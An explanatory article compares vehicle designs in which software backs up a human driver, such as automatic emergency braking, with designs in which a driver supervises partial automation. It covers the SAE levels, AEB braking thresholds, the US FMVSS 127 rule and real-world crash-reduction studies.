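# Software Backing Up Drivers and Drivers Backing Up Software: Two Designs for Vehicle Automation

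## What are the two ways of pairing a driver with software?

Vehicle automation uses software and sensors, such as cameras and radar, to do some or all of the driving. Most automation on sale still needs a person at the wheel, and the person and the software can share the driving in two ways. In the first, the person drives and the software intervenes to prevent a crash. Automatic emergency braking (AEB), for example, brakes when it predicts an imminent collision. In the second, the software drives while the person supervises and corrects it, as in partial automation, which steers and controls speed continuously.

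Describing the same event under each design shows how they differ. A woman is traveling along a highway at a steady speed, some way behind a van, when the van suddenly stops.

Suppose she is driving and the car has AEB. She steers, holds her speed and watches the road, while the software tracks the gap to the van. Most of the time she will see the van's brake lights and slow down, and the software won't intervene. If she has glanced away at the wrong moment, the software brakes for her. Then it releases the brakes and she carries on driving.

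With partial automation switched on in the same car, software steers, holds the speed and keeps the distance to the van while she watches. When the van stops, the software will usually slow the car, and she has nothing to do. If the software fails to detect the van, she has to notice that the car is not slowing, conclude that it won't, and brake.

A driver and software can be paired in two ways, depending on which is the primary and which is the backup. The primary drives continuously, while the backup watches and acts only when the primary seems about to fail. In a machine-backup design, a person is the primary and software is the backup. A human-backup design reverses these roles. The person, the road and the brakes are the same in both designs, and the sensors may be too.

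A backup can go wrong by doing too little or too much. A miss is a failure to act when the primary has made a dangerous error. For example, the emergency brakes stay off while the driver looks down, or the supervising driver does not notice that the car is still closing on a stationary van. A false intervention is an action taken when the primary was right. When a car brakes hard for a shadow on an empty road, this is usually called phantom braking. People make false interventions too, such as by braking hard when the software was already slowing the car in good time.

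### Momentary intervention and continuous control

Besides AEB, three features matter here. Lane departure prevention, also called lane keeping assistance, steers or brakes briefly when a vehicle drifts out of its lane. Adaptive cruise control (ACC) is cruise control that also keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead. Lane centering steers continuously to hold the vehicle in the middle of its lane. Partial automation runs ACC and lane centering together.

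Lane departure prevention and lane centering are easy to mix up because both turn the steering wheel to keep a car between painted lines. Lane departure prevention does nothing while the driver steers properly. With lane centering, the software steers continuously, leaving the driver little to do as long as things go well.

People also use the features differently. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS, 2024), a US research body, points out that crash avoidance features act only when a potential danger arises. They are unobtrusive the rest of the time, so most drivers who have them leave them on. Partial automation works continuously while it is on, but it suits highways and other limited-access roads, and drivers have to switch it on, which most do only occasionally. This complicates comparing the two designs, because a machine backs up the driver on nearly every mile a car travels,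 while a human backs up the software only on the miles the driver chooses. Still, by the institute's count, more than half of the new models on sale in 2023 offered partial automation as standard or as an option.

### What the SAE levels leave out

Most discussion of vehicle automation uses a scale from 0 to 5 maintained by SAE International, an association of engineers. The scale's current definitions, in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), divide up the dynamic driving task, which is steering, speeding up and slowing down, and watching for and responding to whatever happens on the road. The task does not include choosing a destination and a route.

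- Level 0: the driver performs the whole task.
- Level 1: software handles either steering or speed, and the driver does the rest and supervises. ACC by itself is Level 1.
- Level 2: software handles both steering and speed. The driver still has to watch the road, supervise the software and step in when necessary. This is partial automation.
- Level 3: software performs the whole task under limited conditions, such as slow freeway traffic. The person need not supervise but must take over when the system requests it.
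- Level 4: software performs the whole task under limited conditions and also deals with its own failures, for example by pulling over. Nobody has to supervise.
- Level 5: the same as Level 4, on any road and in any conditions that a typically skilled driver could manage.

The levels describe the roles the manufacturer designed, regardless of what people do in practice. A driver who stops watching the road with ACC on still has the role of driver but is neglecting it. The levels also apply to whichever feature is running, so one car can operate at several levels in a single trip.

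The scale covers only one of the two pairings, the one in which a person backs up software. At Level 1, with ACC on, the driver steers and backs up the software's control of speed. At Level 2, the driver backs up the software on both steering and speed. At Level 3, the human backup doesn't have to watch the road but must be ready to take over, and depends on the system to detect its own limits and alert them in time. Levels 4 and 5 are designed to work without a human backup.

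SAE International's scale has no separate level for software that backs up a driver. SAE excludes AEB and lane keeping assistance because they intervene only for a moment and do not change the driver's role. Level 0 therefore covers a driver who performs the whole task "even when enhanced by active safety systems". A 1970s car with almost no electronics is Level 0, and so is a new car with the best emergency braking on the market, provided the driver has switched on no other driving system.

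This choice is defensible for a scale of how much driving the software does, but it has caused confusion, including among specialists. SAE Update's *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2022), a one-page chart for the public, lists AEB as an example of a Level 0 feature, although the standard's text excludes AEB from the taxonomy. *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026), a critical study of the levels, places lane keeping assistance at Level 1 and describes it as keeping the car centered, but that is a description of lane centering, a different feature.

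Kim and colleagues also found that people treat higher levels as more advanced or more desirable, although SAE International defines the levels as nominal, meaning labels without a ranking. This habit matters when comparing the two designs. It ranks a car with excellent emergency braking at the bottom and a car with mediocre steering software that a person supervises two levels higher, but the definitions don't imply that the second car is safer.

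SAE International largely adopted its levels from earlier ones by BASt, the German federal highway institute. In *Comprehensive Definitions for Automated Driving and ADAS*, BASt researchers Gasser, Frey and colleagues objected that a scale of continuous automation hides the functions that act only in near-accidents, despite their effect on safety. They proposed sorting every function by its principle of operation, meaning whether it informs or warns the driver, automates driving continuously, or intervenes temporarily. A temporary intervention overlays the actions of a "primary controller", which can be a person or a machine. SAE International's 2021 text refers to a later version of this scheme, *The Principles of Operation Framework* by Shi, Gasser and colleagues, and classes its own six levels as continuous automation.

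Gasser and colleagues specify that a driver should be able to override a temporary intervention, but they concede that the driver will generally not have time to do so in a near-collision. A Level 2 system has to disengage as soon as the driver asks. In principle, the driver keeps a veto in both designs. The designs differ in whether the driver or the software does the routine work while the other waits to step in.

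### Guardian and Chauffeur

Toyota uses the name Guardian for software that protects a human driver and Chauffeur for software that does the driving. In Toyota's January 2019 description, the driver is always in control except when Guardian anticipates or identifies a crash. Guardian then makes a correction and blends it with the driver's commands. Guardian and Chauffeur use similar technology to perceive the road, predict what others will do and plan a path. Toyota (2020) counts AEB as a modest form of Guardian. The full version, which could also accelerate or change lanes to avoid a collision, was a research project that Toyota was testing only on closed tracks and in simulation in March 2022 (Toyota, 2022).

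Gill Pratt, the head of the Toyota Research Institute, described the company's thinking as "a perpendicular axis to the levels" in Gardner Web's *Toyota Takes Multi-Pronged Approach to Autonomoy*. His colleague Ryan Eustice had given the reason at a 2018 conference, according to Mobility Engineering Tech's *As Early Autonomy Questions Roil the Industry, Toyota Hews to Driver-Enhancement Philosophy*. Eustice argued that the SAE definitions are about relieving the driver of the task, while Guardian keeps the driver driving. The SAE levels measure how much of the driving the software does, and Toyota's axis measures how much the software protects whoever is driving. A car can advance from basic emergency braking to something like a full Guardian and still be at Level 0.

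Toyota uses "Chauffeur" for automation that removes the human from the driving, either in all environments or within a restricted domain, such as known streets in good weather. In his 2019 speech for Toyota, Pratt equated it with Levels 4 and 5. A person in a Chauffeur car is a passenger and has no duty to watch anything. The name is easily misapplied to Tesla's Autopilot, Ford's BlueCruise and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist, which are Level 2 systems that steer the car on the highway while the driver watches and acts as the backup. Toyota called the Level 2 product it planned for its own customers Teammate. In the SAE chart that Toyota reprinted in its 2020 white paper, however, a "traffic jam chauffeur" is at Level 3, where a person still has to be ready to take over.

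A Level 2 system also does not become Chauffeur by covering more of the trip. Walford (2026) reports in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News* that Mercedes-Benz is introducing MB.Drive Assist Pro in selected California cities in December 2026. The system works from point to point instead of only on the highway, but it is still driver assistance, and the driver still has to supervise.

The human-backup design is in effect Chauffeur-style software that nobody yet trusts to drive alone. When Toyota tested Chauffeur prototypes on public roads, for example, it used safety drivers, who watched the software and took over if it went wrong. The prototypes therefore operated as human-backup cars, although SAE International's rules class them as Level 4 or 5 because the level depends on the design intent.

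Sorting by primary and backup gives four arrangements:

| Arrangement | Primary | Backup | Example | SAE level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | Person | None | An older car without AEB | 0 |
| Human with machine backup | Person | Software | A car with AEB | 0 |
| Machine with human backup | Software | Person | Nissan's ProPILOT Assist | 2 |
| Machine alone or with machine backup | Software | None, or other software | A driverless taxi | 4 |

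Real cars do not always fit in one row. Manufacturers usually include crash avoidance features with partial automation, so a driver who supervises a Level 2 system may have AEB running as well. The driver and AEB then both back up the software that does the driving. The boundary of the bottom row is also unclear, because SAE International treats emergency braking in a driverless vehicle as part of the driving system and not as a separate feature, which would make the system its own backup. Toyota planned something more like a true backup for its e-Palette, a driverless shuttle and delivery vehicle. A fleet owner could install any company's self-driving system, and Guardian would run beside it as a redundant check.

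The two designs raise several practical questions. How does software decide that a crash is coming, and how can it share the controls with someone who is still steering? How many crashes does each design prevent, and is any difference due to which one backs up the other, or to the roads, the drivers and the quality of the software? People might drive less carefully once they know that a machine will intervene, and a machine might overrule a driver who was right. The same contrast can be tested in breast-cancer screening, where software can read a mammogram before or after the radiologist. If software comes to drive better than people do, should a person still be the primary, and what would the answer mean for people who oversee AI in other kinds of work?

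## How does automatic emergency braking decide to intervene?

Many times a second, AEB software detects what is ahead of the car, tracks how it is moving and predicts whether the car will hit it. If a crash looks likely, the car warns the driver, adds force if the driver brakes too gently and, as a last resort, brakes by itself. The physics of stopping a car is fairly simple, but choosing when to intervene is harder, because braking too late won't prevent the crash and braking too early will often be unnecessary.

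### From the sensors to the brakes

Most AEB systems use radar, a camera or both. Radar measures the distance to an object and how fast the gap is closing. It works in the dark but is poor at identifying the object. A camera can distinguish a van from a pedestrian and tell which lane the van is in, but it needs light. Mazda's 2015–18 system used a radar or laser sensor, with a camera on some models, according to *2015–23 Mazda advanced driver assistance systems* (2025) by the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), a sister organization of IIHS that studies insurance claims. A version Mazda introduced in 2018 uses the camera to detect pedestrians as well as vehicles.

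A single radar echo or camera frame is weak evidence, so the software matches each new detection with earlier ones and estimates the object's position, speed and acceleration. Several consistent readings make a stray reflection less likely, but the software sometimes has very little time to collect them. In one test written by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, a child-sized dummy walks out from behind two parked cars. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' trade group, calculated that a narrow car would have about 0.35 seconds to recognize the dummy and start braking, and only 0.15 seconds if every tolerance in the layout were at its least favorable limit. In its reply to the carmakers' petitions, NHTSA (2024) accepted that the worst case was stricter than it had intended, and it changed the layout.

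Once it has a track, the software projects the paths of the car and the object forward. If the paths meet, the car can respond in three ways, which NHTSA defines in the rule that makes AEB compulsory, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024):

- Forward collision warning alerts the driver with a sound and a light, and leaves the braking to them.
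- Dynamic brake support adds force when the driver brakes, but not hard enough to avoid the crash.
- Crash imminent braking applies the brakes when the driver has not responded.

The added force can more than halve the stopping distance. In NHTSA's tests of brake support, a robot presses the pedal hard enough to slow the car at 0.4 g, where 1 g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 m/s². From 100 km/h, a car braking at 0.4 g needs about 98 m to stop. At 0.9 g, which is near the limit on a dry road, it needs about 44 m.

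Drivers can usually cancel automatic braking by pressing the accelerator firmly or steering sharply, although designs differ. The US standard neither requires nor forbids such an override. Under the test procedure in *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* (eCFR, the online federal regulations), the tester releases the accelerator within half a second of the warning, so the tests don't show how a car responds to a driver who keeps a foot on the accelerator.

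### Time to collision and required deceleration

Two quantities describe how urgent a situation is. Time to collision is the gap divided by the closing speed, or d/v. Required deceleration is the steady braking that would bring the closing speed to zero just as the gap runs out, or v²/(2d).

Suppose the woman from the earlier example is driving at 20 m/s (72 km/h, or 45 mph) and the van ahead has stopped. We ignore brake lag, the short delay before the brakes reach full force.

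With a gap of 40 m, she has 2.0 seconds and the car needs to slow at 5 m/s², which is firm braking but well within what the car can do. At 25 m she has 1.25 seconds and the car needs 8 m/s², which leaves little in reserve even on a dry road. At 15 m it would need more than 13 m/s², which is more than ordinary tires can provide. If the car brakes at 8 m/s² from there, it hits the van at the square root of 20² − 2 × 8 × 15, or about 12.6 m/s (45 km/h), with only 40% of the kinetic energy it would have had without braking.

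Brake lag makes all of these figures worse. In its calculation, the Alliance assumed that braking builds up at 3 g per second to a peak of 0.9 g, which takes 0.3 seconds. At 20 m/s the car covers nearly 6 m in that time.

The software also has to predict further ahead at higher speeds. Combining the two formulas shows that a car braking at a rate a can avoid contact only if it starts braking when the time to collision is at least v/2a. At 8 m/s², that is about 0.6 seconds at 10 m/s, 1.25 seconds at 20 m/s and 1.7 seconds at 100 km/h. A threshold that works in a town therefore triggers braking too late on a highway.

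Both formulas assume that the other vehicle holds its speed, and they can badly understate the danger when it doesn't. In one US test, two cars are traveling at 80 km/h, as little as 12 m apart, when the front one brakes at up to 0.5 g. At first the closing speed is zero, so the time to collision is infinite. If the braking takes full effect immediately, the gap one second later is about 9.5 m and the simple formula gives 1.9 seconds. But the front car is still slowing, and if the car behind does nothing, they will collide in about 1.2 seconds. To predict the crash in time, the software has to estimate acceleration as well as speed.

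### Why AEB acts late

Engineers have to set a threshold at which the car brakes. In the example with the van, a threshold of 2.0 seconds would let the car stop without much difficulty. But drivers often come within two seconds of a slower or stationary vehicle and then brake, change lanes or watch it turn off the road, so this threshold would cause many false interventions. By 1.25 seconds, a driver who had seen the van would probably have braked already, so inaction is much stronger evidence that something is wrong. Waiting even longer would further reduce false interventions, but AEB would miss more emergencies and more often only reduce the severity of a crash instead of preventing it.

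Real emergencies are rare, which favors waiting. As an invented example, suppose a car approaches something ahead a million times, and 10 of those approaches are real emergencies. If the software brakes in 99% of real emergencies, it catches 9.9 of the 10 on average. The table shows what happens at different false-alarm rates, meaning the share of harmless approaches in which the car brakes anyway.

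| False-alarm rate | Real emergencies caught | False interventions | Share of activations that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.9 | about 1,000 | 99% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9.9 | about 10 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 9.9 | about 1 | 9% |

Even if software correctly holds back on 99.9% of harmless occasions, 99 of every 100 activations can be false when emergencies are rare enough. If p is the proportion of occasions that are emergencies, h the proportion of emergencies caught and f the false-alarm rate, the share of activations that are real is ph / (ph + (1 − p)f). When p is tiny, most activations are real only if f is smaller than p.

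Now suppose that engineers delay the braking slightly, so that the software catches only 9 of the 10 emergencies but its false-alarm rate falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000,000. The car misses about one more emergency but avoids about 999 false interventions. Most drivers would not tolerate the original setting, and each sudden stop would put the car at risk of being hit from behind.

The 10-in-a-million figure may well be too high. NHTSA counted nearly 2.2 million police-reported rear-end crashes involving light vehicles in 2019. Americans drive roughly 3 trillion miles a year, so there is about one such crash every 1.4 million miles, and a car can approach many other vehicles in a single mile. Emergencies that end without a crash are more common, but nobody counts them, so the true base rate is uncertain, though certainly very low.

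### What the US rule requires

In 2016, 20 manufacturers pledged to make AEB standard on nearly all their light vehicles in the United States. They met the last part of that pledge this year, when Stellantis finished adding AEB to its heavier models, according to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026). But the pledge covered only low-speed braking, and NHTSA points out that most deaths and injuries happen in crashes above 40 km/h (25 mph). Congress ordered a binding standard in 2021, and NHTSA issued it in May 2024 as Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127 (FMVSS 127). The agency estimated that the standard would save at least 362 lives a year, at an annual cost of about $354 million.

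The standard covers passenger cars, light trucks and buses weighing up to 10,000 pounds when loaded. AEB must work at speeds between 10 and 145 km/h (6 and 90 mph) when a crash with a vehicle ahead is imminent, and up to 73 km/h (45 mph) for pedestrians. NHTSA chose not to define "imminent". It lets manufacturers decide when the car should brake, provided that the car passes the agency's track tests, which require it to avoid any contact.

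In the tests, the car must stop short of a stationary vehicle from up to 80 km/h without a driver's help, and from up to 100 km/h when the robot brakes. If the car decelerates at 8 m/s², it must start braking at least 1.4 seconds and 31 m before impact to stop from 80 km/h unaided. Other tests use a slow vehicle, a braking vehicle, and pedestrian dummies that cross the road, stand in it or walk along it. Several pedestrian tests are run in both daylight and darkness, but no test involves rain or fog.

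Carmakers asked NHTSA to allow contact at up to 10 km/h, and to let a car pass a test if it succeeded in, say, five runs out of seven. The agency refused both requests. It calculated that allowing low-speed contact with pedestrians would cause 2,192 more minor injuries, 34 more moderate or serious injuries and one more death each year.

Two further tests check that the car does not brake for harmless objects. In the first, it drives at 80 km/h over a steel plate like those road crews lay over trenches, which is flat but can reflect radar strongly. In the second, it drives at the same speed between two parked cars 4.5 m apart. The car may brake lightly in either test, but it fails if automatic braking adds 0.25 g or more to the deceleration that the driver's own braking would produce.

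Two scenarios on a track can catch a known design flaw but cannot measure a false-alarm rate. Even a thousand clean runs would barely distinguish a rate of 1 in 10,000 from 1 in a million, and the table above shows how much that difference matters. NHTSA acknowledged that the tests are not comprehensive and said it would handle other cases through defect investigations and recalls, as it already does with phantom braking.

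Carmakers argued that the no-contact requirement would cause more false interventions. Toyota said that high test speeds would force AEB to act earlier, when no system can determine what the driver ahead intends. Volkswagen made a similar point about pedestrians, who may step back out of the way. NHTSA called these claims largely speculative because the companies had supplied no data on how much false braking would increase. But the agency had no such data either, and its cost-benefit analysis assumed that the rate of false braking would stay the same. The agency relied on a wide margin, since it estimated the benefits at 17 to 21 times the costs.

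The carmakers are right that stopping from a higher speed requires an earlier decision. Whether that leads to more false braking depends on how much the sensors and software improve, and neither side had measured it.

### Switching AEB off

FMVSS 127 bars manufacturers from fitting a control whose only purpose is to turn AEB off, except in vehicles owned by law enforcement agencies. AEB may switch off as a side effect of another setting, such as tow mode or low-range four-wheel drive, but it must normally come back on the next time the driver starts the car. If the system detects that a fault or blocked sensor has taken it below the required performance, it may reduce its functions or shut down, but it must turn on a warning light for the driver.

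The Alliance and Volkswagen wanted drivers to be able to switch AEB off at racetracks, in parades, when supporting cyclists, and in other situations where vehicles move unusually close to people or each other. They cited European data on more than 30,000 vehicles whose drivers could turn AEB off. Only 0.2% of the vehicles had it turned off more than ten times, and drivers turned it off on fewer than 0.005% of about 12 million trips. This is fairly good evidence that an off switch would reduce safety only slightly, at least with the AEB systems in those cars. NHTSA was not persuaded, arguing that American roads and driving habits differ from European ones.

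### The 2029 deadline

The current standard requires new vehicles to comply from September 1, 2029, with an extra year for small manufacturers. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2025) challenged the rule in a federal appeals court in Washington on January 17, 2025, three days before the Trump administration took office. The court paused the case that February at the government's request. In March 2026 the Department of Transportation told the court that it was preparing to propose a two-year extension (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, April 2026).

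On November 24, 2026, NHTSA published a proposal to move the main deadline to September 1, 2031. The agency has not yet extended the deadline, despite the title of its press release, *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. The public will have 60 days to comment once the proposal appears in the Federal Register.

NHTSA's reasoning has changed in two years. In November 2024 it defended the 2029 date by pointing to rapid progress. In an IIHS test at 70 km/h against a stationary vehicle, the share of vehicles that avoided contact on every run had risen from 10% to 56% in one model year. A car with a below-average price had also passed nearly all of the agency's own tests, although it wasn't designed to meet the standard. Now NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, says that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". In preliminary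 tests, model year 2025 vehicles still had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speeds and in low light.

NHTSA lacked data on false braking and its risks when it wrote the rule, and it is now asking for that data too. Perez (2026) reports in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* that Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the delay unnecessary and dangerous. Carmakers still have to meet the 2029 date unless NHTSA adopts the proposal.

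## How many crashes do intervening safety features prevent?

Cars with AEB run into the vehicle ahead about half as often as similar cars without it. Lane departure prevention and pedestrian AEB have much smaller measured effects. Rear-end crashes are only one of many kinds of crash, so even AEB makes a fairly small difference to the total number of insurance claims.

Researchers get these figures by comparing cars in ordinary traffic that have a feature with cars that don't. But the two groups differ in other ways. Cars with AEB are newer on average, and their owners may drive more or fewer miles or use different roads. Researchers account for these differences in two main ways, one using police reports and the other using insurance records.

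### Police reports and quasi-induced exposure

Police reports describe crashes but not how far each car has been driven. Quasi-induced exposure therefore uses a second kind of crash as a substitute for mileage, usually one in which another vehicle hits the car from behind. The driver behind is normally responsible, so a car's chance of being hit this way should depend mainly on how much time it spends in traffic, not on whether it has AEB.

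Suppose cars with AEB travel M miles in total, hit the vehicle in front a times per mile, and are hit from behind c times per mile. They will have aM crashes of the first kind and cM of the second, so the ratio is a/c, whatever the mileage. If cars without AEB hit the vehicle in front b times per mile, their ratio is b/c. Dividing a/c by b/c gives a/b, the comparison researchers want. This works only if c is the same for both groups.

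The largest study to use this method on AEB is PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025). PARTS, the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety, pools data from carmakers and NHTSA, and the nonprofit MITRE Corporation analyzes it. Nine carmakers supplied equipment records for 98 million vehicles. Police in 16 states had reported 21.2 million crashes between 2016 and 2023, and matching the two sets of records identified 7.7 million of the carmakers' vehicles. The counts for two-vehicle rear-end crashes were:

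| | Hit the vehicle in front | Hit from behind | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles with AEB | 115,248 | 364,432 | 0.316 |
| Vehicles without AEB | 467,649 | 618,350 | 0.756 |

The first ratio is 42% of the second, an unadjusted reduction of 58% in crashes with AEB. This overstates AEB's effect because newer cars tend to crash less whether or not they have it. The estimate fell to 49% (95% confidence interval 48% to 50%) when PARTS adjusted for model year, vehicle type, the driver's age and sex, alcohol, weather, light, speed limit and several other factors.

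The interval is narrow because the study is huge, but it accounts only for chance, not for errors in the adjustments, which are hardest to get right for the newest cars. So few cars from model year 2020 onward lacked AEB that PARTS had almost no comparison group. Instead, it measured how crash risk changed from one model year to the next among 2015–19 cars without AEB, assumed that the trend continued, and subtracted it. On that basis, it estimated that AEB prevented 46% of these crashes in model years 2015–17 and 52% in 2021–23. The improvement is plausible, but its size depends partly on the assumed trend.

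The 49% also combines the effects of automatic braking and forward collision warning, since every vehicle with AEB in the study had both. Some of the crashes were prevented because drivers braked after the car warned them.

### Checking the method against mileage

AEB could in principle change c, because a car that brakes suddenly is more likely to be hit from behind. AEB would have caused these crashes, yet they would make it look better than it is, because the method would count them as evidence of more driving.

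PARTS tested this using actual mileage in *Advanced Driver Assistance System Crash Rate Assessment Using Vehicle-Specific Mileage Data* (2025). Nine carmakers supplied odometer readings for 8.6 million vehicles, from dealer visits or from the cars' own data connections. Each company provided data on one small SUV and one pickup. Per mile, cars with AEB were hit from behind either less often than cars without it or about equally often. According to *PARTS*, NHTSA's web page on the partnership, the mileage data gave a 50% reduction in front-to-rear crashes, compared with 48% from the crash-based method.

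This is good evidence that quasi-induced exposure works for AEB. It also suggests that phantom braking does not cause enough rear-end crashes to raise the overall rate. However, averages could still hide a problem with a particular vehicle model, and the mileage data did not include the driver's age or sex.

Carmakers have an interest in these results, and PARTS works by consensus, so any partner can block a decision. PARTS also combined data from at least three manufacturers in every vehicle class to keep the companies anonymous, so nobody outside the partnership can tell whose AEB works best. But the partnership has published weak results for other features that the same companies sell, which makes it less likely that the AEB figure is just advertising.

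The PARTS data show whether a vehicle left the factory with a feature, but not whether the feature was on when the vehicle crashed. Insurance studies usually have the same limitation. This probably matters little for AEB, which few drivers turn off, and more for lane features, which drivers turn off more often. All of these estimates also include the effect of any change in how people drive once they have the feature.

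### Injuries, older drivers and slippery roads

AEB can also help without preventing a crash, by slowing the car before it hits. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) sorted the same crashes by the worst injury that police recorded. AEB reduced rear-end crashes with a moderate or worse injury by 55%, slightly more than it reduced rear-end crashes overall. That reduction includes both crashes that AEB prevented and crashes that it made milder, and the method cannot separate the two.

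The reduction was smaller for crashes with a fatal or serious injury, at 42% (interval 36% to 47%). PARTS suggests that these crashes more often involve very high speeds or an impaired driver, which AEB may be unable to handle. There were too few fatal crashes to estimate the effect on deaths alone.

Only about 1% of the rear-end crashes in the injury study killed or seriously injured anyone. AEB's best-established effect is therefore on a kind of crash that is very common but rarely deadly.

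The effect also varies with the driver's age. PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (August 2026) gives the partnership's estimates by age group. AEB prevented 52% of rear-end crashes for drivers under 25, 50% for those aged 25 to 64, 42% for those aged 65 to 74, and 35% for those aged 75 or over. This is odd if automatic braking alone prevents the crashes, since the braking doesn't depend on the driver's age. Older drivers may respond more slowly to the warning or brake less firmly. They may also have different kinds of crashes, such as more at intersections, where AEB is less effective.

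In its August report, PARTS looked for conditions in which an unusually large share of the cars that rear-ended another had AEB, and found them on curves and on ice and snow. On ice, the tires may have too little grip to stop the car in time, and on a curve the sensors may lose track of the vehicle ahead. Other differences between the crashes could explain part of the pattern, so PARTS treats it as a guide to further research. The report did not produce a new estimate of how many crashes AEB prevents.

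### What the Mazda claims show

Insurers learn about many small crashes that never reach the police. To compare cars, researchers use claim frequency, which is the number of claims divided by insured vehicle years. Two cars insured for six months each add up to one insured vehicle year. Because insured vehicle years measure time and not distance, the analysis has to adjust for differences between drivers and places. HLDI adjusted for the car's model and year, the state, the density of vehicles in the area, and the driver's age, sex and marital status, among other factors.

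HLDI's Mazda bulletin of December 2025 covers 11.3 million insured vehicle years. Mazda sold its features in packages, so HLDI could not isolate the effects of most of them. Instead, it compared Mazdas that had each of six bundles with Mazdas that had none of the bundled features. The table gives the change in claims under three kinds of coverage. Collision pays for damage to an at-fault driver's own car, property damage liability pays for damage to other people's vehicles and property, and bodily injury liability pays for other people's injuries.

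| Bundle | Features | Collision | Property damage liability | Bodily injury liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | AEB and forward collision warning | −2.6% | −13% | −9% |
| B | A plus ACC, lane departure warning and automatic high beams | about −4% | −16% | −18% |
| C | B plus lane departure prevention | −5% | −19% | −21% |
| D | C with newer AEB that detects pedestrians | −16% | −30% | No clear change |
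| E | D plus a driver fatigue alert | −13% | −23% | No clear change |
| F | E plus automatic braking in reverse | −17% | −39% | −21%, but not statistically significant |

(The collision figure for bundle B follows from two of HLDI's other results, a 6% rise in the average claim and a 2% rise in total payments.)

Bundle A, which is basic AEB, reduced collision claims by only 2.6%. It could still have a large effect on rear-end crashes, because a car hits the vehicle in front in only a small share of the crashes it is in. In the PARTS data, about 583,000 of the 7.7 million vehicles in crashes, or 8%, had hit the vehicle in front in a two-vehicle crash. Halving that 8% would prevent about 4% of all the crashes a car is in. The other crashes include collisions at intersections, with poles and in parking lots, as well as crashes that other drivers cause. When AEB makes a crash less severe without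 preventing it, there is also still a claim.

Property damage liability claims fell by much more, 13%. A driver who hits the car in front is usually at fault and damages someone else's property, so rear-end crashes account for a larger share of these claims. A driver who hits a tree may damage only their own car, which collision coverage pays for.

Bundle A saved almost nothing on collision payments because the average claim rose by about 4%. AEB may prevent mostly cheap crashes, leaving the expensive ones, and sensors make repairs more expensive.

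The largest improvement in collision claims comes between bundles C and D, when Mazda introduced a newer AEB system. Pedestrian detection alone is unlikely to explain the improvement, since crashes with pedestrians are rare. HLDI expected the newer system to work better, particularly at higher speeds. But D came on later cars, when few new Mazdas lacked the features, so the comparison is less certain.

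Smaller differences between the bundles are hard to interpret. Bundle E did worse than D, although a fatigue alert is unlikely to cause crashes. Bundle F accounts for only 2% of the insured time, and much of its advantage may come from low-speed braking in reverse, which HLDI has found very effective in other studies. Every bundle after A also includes ACC, which the driver has to supervise. The full bundles therefore mix the two designs, and their results don't isolate the effect of software backing up a driver.

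HLDI's result for the heads-up display is another reason for caution. The display projects the car's speed and other information onto the windshield and doesn't control the brakes or steering, yet cars with it had 9% fewer bodily injury claims, the same reduction as cars with basic AEB. HLDI suggests that the display keeps drivers' eyes on the road. That may be right, but people who pay for a well-equipped Mazda may also drive more safely in ways the adjustments miss. If so, the same error could inflate the figures for the bundles.

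### Lane departure warning and prevention

PARTS found that lane departure warning alone reduced single-vehicle road departures by 2%, with an interval from a 1% increase to a 5% reduction, so it may have had no effect. Vehicles that also had lane departure prevention, which steers back toward the lane, had 5% fewer departures (interval 3% to 8%). Adding lane centering made no clear difference. For crashes with a moderate or worse injury, PARTS estimated a 9% reduction from lane departure prevention combined with a warning.

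These estimates are less secure than the one for AEB. Without adjustment, PARTS's counts would suggest that lane departure prevention reduced road departures by 32%. Adjusting for newer cars, different drivers and other factors lowers that to 5%. Because the correction is so much larger than the result, a modest error in it could double the result or eliminate it. The control crashes, in which another vehicle hits the car from behind, are also a poorer match. They happen mostly in traffic, whereas cars tend to run off fast rural roads, so they are a doubtful measure of exposure to road departures.

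*Estimating Effectiveness of Lane Keeping Assist Systems in Fatal Road Departure Crashes* (Scharber, 2024) gives a much higher figure. Using NHTSA's records of fatal crashes from 2016 to 2022, it estimates that lane keeping assist, together with the lane departure warning that came with it, reduced fatal road departure crashes by 24%. The interval runs from 2% to 42% because the sample included only 519 vehicles with the feature that had left the road. The kind of crash Scharber studied killed 4,889 people a year, so that interval would mean between about 100 and about 2,000 lives saved a year.

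Part of the gap between 5% and 24% probably comes from how the studies defined the relevant crashes. Scharber counted the crashes that lane departure prevention was designed for, in which a car drifted off a road with a speed limit of at least 40 mph. She left out cars that skidded or swerved to avoid something. PARTS used a broader category, which included slower roads where many systems do not operate. Scharber also could not look up individual cars, so she kept only models on which the feature was either standard or unavailable. Other safety features that came with it, such as AEB or blind spot warning, may account for some of the effect she measured.

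Scharber cites research suggesting that perhaps half of drivers turn lane features off or never turn them on. If half the cars in the PARTS study got no benefit for that reason, a 5% reduction across all the cars would mean a reduction of about 10% in those using the feature. This assumes that drivers who use the feature are otherwise similar to those who don't.

The state of the driver may matter too. Alcohol was involved for nearly 40% of the drivers in Scharber's road departures, but only about 3% of those in the control crashes. Once AEB has stopped a car, the immediate danger is usually over, but lane departure prevention steers only for a moment and leaves the same drunk or sleepy driver traveling at full speed.

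### Pedestrians and heavy vehicles

In its January 2025 study, PARTS found that pedestrian AEB reduced frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles by 9% (interval 3% to 14%). PARTS later estimated a 10% reduction (1.5% to 18%) in such crashes that killed or seriously injured someone. The benefit is probably real, but it is far smaller than the 49% reduction in rear-end crashes.

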